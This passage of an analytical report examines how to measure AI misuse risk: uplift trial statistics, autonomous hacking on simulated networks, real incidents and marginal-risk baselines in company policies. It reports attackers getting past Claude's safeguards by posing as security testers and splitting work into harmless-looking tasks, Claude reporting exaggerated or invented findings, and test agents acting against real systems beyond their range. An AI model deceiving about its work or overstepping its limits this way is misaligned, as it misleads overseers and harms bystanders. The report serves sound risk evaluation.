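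(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂].

For Active Site, the margin is about 7.5 percentage points around an observed difference of −1.4, so the interval runs from about −9 to +6. In the invented Heron study, the margin is 24 points around an observed difference of 20, so the true uplift could be zero even though the observed uplift looks large.

Suppose that 6 percent of novices complete a task without a model, and that researchers want to detect a rise to 12 percent. They choose a two-sided test at the usual 5 percent level and want 80 percent power. With *p̄* as the average of the two rates, here 9 percent, the number of people they need in each group is

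*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

This gives about 356 people per group, more than four times as many as Active Site had. Active Site used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement and would need about 280 per group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of P < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, which would raise the number to about 600.

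The trial was underpowered because fewer people finished the core tasks than Active Site had expected. It had predicted that 18.8 percent of the control group and 40.4 percent of the group with models would finish, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. Experts and skilled forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting 12 and 27 percent. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the control group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

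Romero-Severson and colleagues would drop significance tests from uplift studies. They argue that people vary too much and that researchers learn more by recording where participants go wrong and how the AI affects their mistakes. In early sessions, one version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Observations like this can help a developer design safeguards, but they don't show how large the effect might be, which an official needs to know when deciding on a release.

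### What a null result permits

A null result means there was no statistically significant difference between the groups. Active Site's null result is enough to conclude that mid-2025 models did not hugely improve novices' chances of completing these tasks, but not that the models gave no help.

Suppose an official initially thought the models were equally likely to double the odds of completion or to have no effect. The trial had a 64 percent chance of a null result if the models doubled the odds, and about a 95 percent chance if they had no effect. A null result alone should therefore lower the official's probability of a doubling from 50 percent to about 40 percent. If the official had instead been considering a tripling, its probability would fall from 50 percent to about 22 percent. The control group did slightly better in the trial, which is somewhat stronger evidence against uplift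 than a null result alone.

A null result is more useful if the official decides in advance how much uplift would be tolerable, then checks whether the top of the confidence interval falls below that limit. With a limit of 10 percentage points, Active Site's trial would pass on the simple calculation above, which puts the top at about 6. But that calculation is unreliable with so few successes. The team's own interval for the ratio extends to 2.62, which would raise a 6.6 percent success rate to about 17 percent. That is an increase of nearly 11 points, so the trial would narrowly fail. The official would therefore need to fix the method in advance as well as the limit.

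Small studies with positive results need the same caution. Gupta and colleagues list an Anthropic trial with eight to ten people per group in which Claude Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 2.53. That estimate is very uncertain, but the trial contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to the model in 2025. Anthropic may have been right to act on weak evidence, since a false alarm would have done far less harm than a missed danger.

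### Objections to uplift studies

Uplift studies lag behind the models they assess. Companies launched four new frontier models while Active Site's trial ran, and its results came out about six months after it ended. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers can apply to every model. This approach would help only where a developer can tighten safeguards after release, so it would not work for open-weight models. Active Site's participants could also switch between models, so their results are weak evidence about any particular one.

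The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. A leading set of biology test questions cost more, at $2.9 million, so METR's author considers skilled staff a greater obstacle than money. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had worked on uplift studies. The solutions it describes include shared libraries of standard tasks, which would save each team from designing its own.

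Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Gupta and colleagues defend excluding experts on the grounds that they can already plan such attacks, so including them would inflate the measured uplift. This is a weak argument, because comparing them with equally skilled experts who lack the model would account for what they can already do. Their better argument is that many company policies ask specifically whether a model gives novices a dangerous ability they lacked. But a model could also help a trained biologist do something that was just out of reach, so a null result in novices provides little reassurance about experts or states. In a 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that PhD-level biologists with a model scored 0.64 on a written protocol task, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. METR's author wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now,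 although experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

Substitute tasks can overstate or understate the risk a model poses. Active Site gave its participants a working laboratory and all their materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. This made success easier for both groups, but it also removed a stage where a model might have helped. The virus they produced was simpler to make than influenza, and nobody had to join the tasks into one continuous project. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend first describing the attacker and the attacker's resources, then choosing a task to match, and letting participants attempt later stages even if they fail earlier ones. Better design can make substitute tasks more realistic, but safety and ethics will always prevent researchers from fully reproducing a real attack.

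Finally, participants may use the models badly. In Active Site's trial, 40 percent of those with models never uploaded a photograph, though this might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. If real attackers use models equally badly, the trial measures their uplift accurately. But attackers may be more persistent than paid students, and people are getting better at using AI. Other companies can also build tools that make a model easier to use, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, notes that software that lets a model plan and use other tools can make it more capable. However, participants who used the models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone may not be enough. Training participants for longer and paying them for success would help show how much uplift the trials miss.

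A METR author advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Classifiers against biological misuse probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waited for a positive result would have to delay its release or go ahead without adequate protection.

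## Trials and incidents with realistic attackers

Most uplift studies recruit novices, often students, who have no reason to hide what they are doing. A ransomware gang or an intelligence service has different resources and concerns, so anyone designing a realistic trial first has to decide which attacker to imitate.

### Describing the attacker

A useful description of an attacker covers skill, team size, money, time, motive, access and tolerance of detection. Skill and team size determine which steps the attacker can already do. Money and time limit how many times the attacker can fail and try again. Motive determines what counts as success, since a ransomware gang will take any victim who pays, while a spy may be targeting one particular ministry.

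An attacker's access includes access to both the target and the model. An employee, for example, starts inside the target's network. A customer of a hosted model faces classifiers that someone with an open-weight model does not, though the open-weight model may be weaker. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured open-weight models as 6 to 10 months behind in hacking ability in 2025, and found in 2026 that the gap had narrowed.

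An attacker's tolerance of detection depends on how much being noticed would harm the operation. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. That might not matter to a ransomware gang that can finish overnight, but it would ruin an operation that has to stay hidden for a year.

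The following profiles are illustrations.

| Attacker | Resources | Main obstacle | Most useful help from a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | A few hundred dollars and spare evenings | Cannot carry out most steps | Doing the whole attack |
| Small criminal gang | Some experience, bought tools, several weeks | Each victim takes hours of skilled work | Attacking many victims at once |
| Trained insider | Legitimate access and one speciality | Gaps outside that speciality | Filling those gaps |
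| State group | Expert staff and years of funding | Well-defended targets and the need to stay hidden | Finding unknown flaws quietly |

Suppose Heron, the invented model, can turn a published software flaw into a working break-in but cannot find new flaws. A novice who would otherwise have failed can now get into any organisation that is slow to install updates. The gang saves a little money, because it would otherwise have bought a similar tool. The state group gains nothing, because its target installed the update months ago. A model that found new flaws but needed an expert to direct it would help the state group a lot and the novice very little.

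### Experts or novices

Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) finds that most hacking thresholds in company policies are based on whether a model helps people with little expertise. They generally leave out highly skilled, well-funded groups, although these groups may be able to do the most harm.

Some biosecurity researchers think this is the wrong way round. An expert knows what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, so a model becomes useful to experts before it becomes useful to novices. A regulator who waits for novices to succeed in a trial will get the warning late. The usual reply is that novices are far more numerous. For each group, the extra harm to expect from a release is

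extra harm = *N* × *a* × Δ*p* × *H*,

where *N* is the number of people in the group, *a* is the share who would attempt an attack, Δ*p* is the model's uplift in their chance of success, and *H* is the harm from a successful attack.

Suppose that one person in a million would try to commit mass murder with a pathogen. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but an expected 0.2 among the 200,000 with biology doctorates. For the experts to add as much expected harm, their uplift multiplied by the harm per attack would have to be 1,500 times as large as the novices'. That is possible, for example if a model raised a novice's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points and an expert's by 15, and their attacks did equal harm.

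The calculation also assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to attempt an attack. Scientists with graduate degrees worked on weapons for Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. One American expert attacker is five times the number that the one-in-a-million rate predicts, though a single case is a poor basis for a better estimate.

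Even if novices account for most of the harm, an official worried mainly about them would learn more from a trial with partly trained people, because the results of partly trained people should change before those of novices.

There is little evidence on who gains more from AI in hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run for AISI, of 157 people in several skill tiers, half of whom had AI models from 2025. On the easiest of three complete attacks, the models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. The uplift was generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. Refusals also hindered half of the participants who had a model.

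RAND, which ran the trial, then gave the same challenges to AI agents, which can run commands themselves instead of advising a person. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, using models publicly available as of April 2026, solved every challenge in under an hour at a total cost of less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge. RAND published the human trial in late May, when its reassuring result for novices was probably already out of date.

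Accounts of NeuroGrid, a public hacking contest with 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams, disagree about which teams AI helped most. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that the AI teams' advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reported that elite teams completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks with AI, and that less-skilled teams did worse. The contest is weak evidence for either side, both because the accounts conflict and because teams registered in one category or the other, so the groups may have differed in skill from the start.

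### Attacks on simulated networks

Since agents can now carry out attacks alone, many recent trials don't include a human attacker. Testers put the model on a cyber range (a practice network), give it a goal and let it run. In effect, they are simulating an attacker who can start the program but has no other skills.

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a small company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5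 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version also solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier one could not.

| Model | Range | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (first report) | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (later report) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview (first version) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview (newer version) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
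| Mythos Preview (newer version) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs are too few to rank models that perform similarly. With 3 successes in 10, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7 to 65 percent, and with 6 in 10 it is about 26 to 88 percent. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about 37 percent of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

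Neither of these ranges had defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the models. If runs are independent and nobody notices the failures, a model that succeeds in 30 percent of runs has an 83 percent chance of at least one success in five (1 − 0.7^5). If the first failure alerts a security team that locks the attacker out, the chance stays at 30 percent.

AISI then built Zero Energy, a harder network that follows many of the practices security professionals recommend. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95 percent confidence, a true success rate of at least 78 percent on this network.

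The models started with network access but no passwords, and had to obtain the administrator's credentials for the research division. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that speed, a gang that started on a Friday evening could be in control the next morning. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the range had taken five months to build. AISI's chief executive had expected the range to hold for much longer.

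Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be in a real company. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond to alerts. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. A router error also let the models reach internal systems without first taking over the outer machines. However, Zorz notes that a bigger budget, better tools or a human guiding the agent might have improved the models' results.

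The safeguards were also off, so the trial imitates an attacker with an unprotected copy of the model, such as a thief who has stolen the weights. It is only weak evidence about what a novice could do with an ordinary account, but much stronger evidence about what the model can do. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's decision to place both Astra models at its "Critical" threshold for hacking. Policies that refer to well-defended targets are harder to apply because, as the Frontier Model Forum finds, companies agree little on what good security practice is.

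Irregular, a security testing firm, gave GPT-6 Astra current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws to attack. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, describes large improvements over an earlier model on easy, medium and hard tasks, but neither model solved any task in the top category, "Elite". A state group with its own specialists might care most about that category.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes an early attempt to add a defender, with Claude Opus 4.6 playing both sides. On a simulated company network without a defender, the attacker won in 4 hours and 11 minutes. With one, it won in 12 hours and 9 minutes in one run and in 4 hours and 45 minutes in another. The defender delayed the attacker by about eight hours in the first run and half an hour in the second, so two runs are not enough to estimate how much a defender helps. An eight-hour delay could still give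 a company time to respond if its security staff only arrive in the morning.

### How large a jump was Mythos?

Results on a few ranges do not show whether a model is an unusual advance or the next step in a steady trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and compared models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90 percent confidence interval, 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

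Most of those tests measure how well a model writes exploits for known flaws. Epoch AI found the evidence on discovering new flaws much less clear. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May, just after some companies got access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

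The Frontier Model Forum has argued that the latest models follow long-term trends and are not a sudden jump. It cites a largely accurate forecast that scores on a software engineering test would rise from roughly 60 to 87 percent between early 2025 and early 2026. Epoch AI's finding can still be right, because a model can be on trend in ordinary programming and ahead of trend in writing exploits.

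A model that is better at writing exploits is most useful to attackers who could not write them themselves. A state group already employs people who can, so it would gain more from a model that found new flaws. The June evidence for a jump in ability was weakest for finding new flaws.

### Planning exercises in biology

Trials with realistic attackers are much less developed in biology. In an exercise RAND published in 2024, small teams of researchers spent up to seven weeks playing attackers planning a large biological attack. All had the internet, and some also had a language model. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were.

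The exercise was realistic in that it gave teams a deadline and an overall objective instead of test questions. But it had only about a dozen main teams, and the models it used are now several generations old, so it should carry almost no weight in a decision about a current model.

Later studies have each kept part of its design. Amazon's study kept the written plans and used far more people, but gave them a narrower task. Active Site replaced the plans with laboratory work. Neither study required people to acquire supplies or avoid attention, and those steps may be what stops many real attackers. An official judging biological risk therefore has to combine these partial trials with expert opinion about the stages the trials leave out.

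### Misuse in the real world

Observed misuse is also evidence. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The company estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people stepped in for a few important decisions. The attackers posed as security testers and divided the operation into harmless-looking tasks. They got into a small number of the targets. Claude sometimes reported exaggerated or invented findings.

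The incident showed that a well-funded group would choose to use the model, which a laboratory trial could not have shown because researchers give participants the model. These attackers presumably had alternatives and still considered Claude worth the effort and the risk of exposure. They also faced both the safeguards on ordinary accounts and their victims' actual defences in the same operation. The safeguards did not prevent the attack, but monitoring later detected it.

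The campaign is also relevant to the dispute about experts. If staff time was the bottleneck and the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, the same staff could have run five to ten times as many operations as without it. A study that measured only whether an expert could complete one break-in would not detect this increase, because the expert would probably have succeeded without the model.

But the 80 to 90 percent figure is Claude's share of the work, not a measure of uplift. Nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group would have attacked or breached without Claude. Anthropic's account was also the main public source, and outsiders could not check the estimate against the logs.

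Fox notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the *International AI Safety Report* discussed AI hacking largely in hypothetical terms in 2025 but covered real incidents in 2026. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), suspected Chinese attackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. The five biology cases that Anthropic reported blocking are harder to interpret because it is unclear whether any of the work would have led to harm.

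The number of known incidents is a poor measure of how much misuse occurs. A developer can see only what happens on its own service, and it notices clumsy attackers more easily than careful ones. An official should therefore take a confirmed incident seriously without treating a year with no known incidents as proof of safety.

### The price of realism

Making a trial more realistic usually makes it harder to include a control group. Suppose researchers gave eight experienced teams six weeks each to attack a defended copy of a hospital network, four with Heron and four without. If three teams succeeded with Heron and one without it, chance would produce a gap at least that large in Heron's favour about 24 percent of the time. Only a result close to four against none would be convincing. Sperisen and colleagues want trials with active defenders, but note that these are much more complex and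 expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill.

Comparing models on the same network takes fewer resources than a trial with human teams. GPT-5.6 Sol served as a rough control for the Astra models, and its complete failure is good evidence that they can do something it could not. The comparison does not show how much any of these models would add to a human team, which AISI did not measure. An official could use model-only runs to decide which models to test with human teams.

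Secrecy makes the results harder to check. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a critic who objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that it was unclear what part humans had played. Testers have reasons to keep some details private, because developers could train a model on a published network and attackers could learn from the transcripts. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) instead provides open practice networks on which researchers can compare models under the same prompts and step limits. Its conclusion in June that frontier systems were not yet reliable end-to-end attackers shows how quickly such findings go out of date, though its networks differ from Zero Energy. A regulator could get some of the benefits of both secrecy and openness by repeating a few secret runs itself and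 publishing the number of attempts, the budget and the conditions.

Realism can also put bystanders at risk. AISI gave agents internet access during a hacking test because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people and systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work around the start of October.

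Evidence from real incidents avoids the problems of simulation, but it becomes available only after someone has access to the model. Releasing the model to a small group first does not fully solve this, because people who pass a background check are the least likely to misuse it. A trial without incidents among vetted hospital security teams would therefore be weak evidence of what criminals would do with the same model.

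## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Uplift studies and realistic trials show how much more people can do with a model than without it. What that means for a release depends on what they would otherwise have used. A few years ago that was mostly a search engine, but now it is often another AI model, and the same result can look alarming or trivial depending on which of these the new model is compared with.

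Marginal risk is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it:

marginal risk = E[harm | release] − E[harm | no release].

*CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over a fixed period. It notes that this risk depends on the conditions of deployment as well as the model, and can change with those conditions.

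Suppose that without any modern AI, criminals would carry out 25 serious break-ins a year at a country's hospitals, each costing $2 million. Existing models have raised the number to 40, and releasing a new model, Heron, would raise it to 46. Heron's marginal risk is then 6 break-ins, or $12 million, a year. If Heron were the only modern AI model, however, it would raise the number from 25 to 44, an increase of 19 break-ins, or $38 million, a year.

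*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* names these two comparisons. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Heron's marginal risk is $38 million on the pre-AI baseline and $12 million on the post-AI one. The larger figure describes how dangerous Heron is, and the smaller one describes how much harm blocking it would prevent if nothing else changed.

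### The Kapoor and Bommasani framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models. The steps work for other releases too:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without the model.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
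4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applied a six-step framework for assessing marginal risk to seven studies of different kinds of misuse, from scam emails to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. None of the six was enough on its own to show that open-weight models had increased the risk, though the paper did not conclude that those studies were wrong.

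Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but open-weight models made them much easier for non-experts to produce, and many of the models could run on a phone or laptop.

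Their conclusion about software flaws has held up poorly. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improved models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By late 2026, models could take over AISI's hardened practice network without human help. Those models were closed, so the result does not directly refute a claim about open-weight ones, but it is reason enough to redo the analysis. Because Kapoor and colleagues listed their assumptions, it is easy to see which ones to check.

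The framework does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and it covers only risks that people have already thought of. Kapoor and colleagues therefore do not offer it as a complete method for making release decisions.

Active Site, Amazon and RAND have since run controlled studies that supply some of the missing measurements, but all three compared people who had AI with people who did not. The studies therefore provide little evidence about what one more model adds to those already on sale.

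Other researchers estimate the risk by modeling whole attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with the risk when nobody uses language models, based on historical frequencies, past cases and expert review, and then estimates how much language models would add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes a similar approach to scenarios such as ransomware attacks on small businesses. Its estimates assume that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI, so they measure the marginal risk of AI in general rather than of a particular release. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models.

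### Which baseline companies use

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to their models' risk relative to that of competitors' models. The table combines these findings with later policy text where it exists.

| Company and date of policy | What the company compares its model with | Baseline |
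|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | For new biological and chemical weapons, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Pre-AI for that threshold, though competitors' models can affect the decision |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | For helping novices make known weapons, the tools available in 2021 | Pre-AI for that threshold, though competitors' models can affect the safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | For security levels, public models with weaker security | Post-AI |
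| Meta, February 2025 | Existing tools, including other frontier models | Post-AI |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools, including open-weight models | Post-AI |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research and existing tools, such as internet search | Unclear |

OpenAI and Anthropic use one baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and may use another to decide what to do about it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model can cross a threshold because it helps novices far more than the tools of 2021 did. If another developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may then reduce its own safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.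 In May, OpenAI (2026) said this framework was still the foundation of its approach.

Anthropic's provision has changed several times. In 2023 the company would have loosened its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments. By October 2024 it might do so if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the previous version as a commitment to reduce the absolute risk from its models regardless of what others did, but omits the provision about competitors, which Williams and colleagues quote from the May 2025 text.

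Anthropic's current policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the world could end up less safe. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If a comparison with other developers plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. These requirements make it harder to use the argument quietly, but they do not limit the total risk.

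### How permitted increases add up

Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the current level of risk by no more than 10 percent, and each new model raises it by 8 percent. Every model passes, but after ten releases the risk is 2.16 times its original level (1.08^10), and after twenty it is 4.66 times.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep". Each decision compares the new model with a world that previous decisions have already made more dangerous, so nobody has to approve the doubling as a whole. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk could rise undetected, and notes that companies still use different baselines.

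Developers could also pass the test by taking smaller steps, as a LessWrong post titled *marginal risk is bs* points out. A single release that added 16.6 percent to the risk would break the 10 percent rule, but two releases that each added 8 percent would reach the same level and both pass. Small increases also add up across developers. If ten companies each add 1 percent in a month, the total risk rises by about 10 percent.

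A percentage limit also allows larger increases as the risk grows. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, since a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. If the original risk of a catastrophe was 1 percent a year, the first release in the example adds 0.08 percentage points and the tenth adds 0.16. An absolute limit of 0.1 points per release would block the fourth release. But developers could still add 0.08 points at a time indefinitely, so an absolute limit slows the accumulation of risk but doesn't end it.

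The example assumes that defences do not improve. Defenders would cancel out each 8 percent rise in risk if they cut the risk by about 7.4 percent between releases. A regulator relying on this would need evidence that defences were improving that fast. Evidence from one kind of harm would not apply to another, because software companies can fix a flaw in days, while a new vaccine takes much longer.

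### "It is already available"

Developers often argue that blocking a model achieves nothing because attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. For this to be right, six things must be true:

1. Another model or tool can give the same harmful help.
2. Its safeguards are no harder to get past.
3. Attackers know about it and would switch to it.
4. Having both models is no more useful to them than having one.
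5. The alternative will stay available.
6. Blocking the new model would not change what other developers do.

Companies struggle to measure what their own models can do. Williams and colleagues point out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections while unsure whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. A company that knows a competitor's model only from public test scores will be even less sure what that model can do, and it has a commercial reason to overestimate the model's abilities. Testers can run the same prompts on several models, as they did in the dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the answers to a few prompts match, that is good evidence that the models are comparable on those prompts, but weaker evidence that they would be comparable in a six-week attack.

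An attacker can substitute a model with weak safeguards only if it is capable enough. FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 far cheaper to jailbreak than Fable 5, but Fable's safeguards can still matter if Grok's answers are less useful to an attacker.

Attackers may not know which model would help them most. Williams and colleagues suggest that a terrorist might choose a well-known model over a more dangerous but obscure one, and fail as a result. Switching from a hosted model to an open-weight one can also be hard, because the attacker has to find and set up suitable hardware.

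Models with different strengths may be more dangerous together. Anthropic assumed otherwise when it discounted the four exploits that Trajectory Labs built with Fable 5.1 and a weaker model. Testers could check this assumption by giving the weaker model the same targets and budget without Fable. If the weaker model failed alone, Fable contributed something even though its safeguards stopped it from writing the whole exploit.

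An alternative on a company's servers may also disappear next week, when the company fixes a classifier or closes the attacker's account, while an open-weight model will remain available. A decision to release on these grounds can affect later decisions, because the next developer can point to two available models instead of one. Williams and colleagues warn of a "race to the bottom", in which a single company with poor safeguards leads the rest to weaken theirs.

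### When several models would each be enough

The marginal-risk argument is most misleading when harm is overdetermined, meaning that any one of several models would be enough to cause it. Suppose three equally capable models are on the market, and any of them would let a criminal gang shut down a hospital. If only one were withdrawn, the gang would use another. Each model therefore has a marginal risk of zero, although withdrawing all three would prevent the attack.

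Marginal risk also depends on the order of release. If three companies release identical models one after another, the first model carries all the marginal risk and the other two carry none. A rule based on marginal risk alone would block the first release and approve the other two.

Courts have faced a similar problem with asbestos. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company could say that the worker would have developed the cancer without its contribution. Some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable.

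Overdetermination can shrink marginal risk even when no single model is certain to cause harm. Initially, *marginal risk is bs* argued that, with three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter replied with an example in which three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of building a superintelligent AI able to kill everyone. The first such system decides what happens, and it has a 90 percent chance of being unsafe. One developer alone creates a 72 percent risk of catastrophe. The second adds 14.4 percentage points, and the third adds only 2.88, about a thirty-first of the total. The author accepted the correction and added that the developers' risks are probably correlated because they use similar technology.

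Many harms add up across models. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, a second one with the same fault harms additional people. Williams and colleagues give the example of two models that each have a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, which together carry nearly twice the risk of one. An official should therefore ask whether one more model would harm additional people or only add another way of harming the same people.

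When any one of several models is enough to cause a harm, the right baseline also depends on who is deciding. A company that controls only one of three equivalent models may be right that withdrawing it would prevent nothing. A regulator with power over all three can withdraw them together, so it should calculate the marginal risk of all three as a group.

### Easier tools and earlier mistakes

A model with no new capabilities can still add risk if it is easier to use than existing models. Suppose 1,000 criminals want to attack hospitals, and Heron would raise each one's chance of success by 20 percentage points. An equally capable open-weight model is already available, but only 200 of the criminals can get it running, so it causes 40 extra successful attacks. Releasing Heron on a website that anyone can use would cause another 160. Kapoor and colleagues found the same pattern in fake sexual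 images, where the main change was in who could make them.

Comparing the two models' best scores would miss this difference. A better test gives the same task to people of ordinary skill, some using Heron and some using the existing model, and includes their setup time.

The alternative may also be available only because of an earlier mistake. Suppose a regulator approved another hosted model, Kestrel, after a test that missed its hacking ability. Heron's developer says that Heron is no worse. This is correct on a post-AI baseline, and blocking Heron while leaving Kestrel alone might prevent little harm. But the regulator can also order Kestrel's developer to improve the model's safeguards or withdraw it. A comparison that treats Kestrel as permanent leaves out that option.

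If Kestrel were an open-weight model, nobody could recall it, and the regulator would have to accept that the baseline had changed. So an existing model should count fully in the baseline only if its developer cannot withdraw or repair it.

Some developers might go further and argue that a competitor will soon release something just as dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* objects that each company could then act recklessly because it expects the others to. A company that includes its own earlier models in the baseline creates a similar problem, because it can use one release to justify the next. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects this as a basis for open-weight releases, calling it a "slippery slope".

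### How much time a block buys

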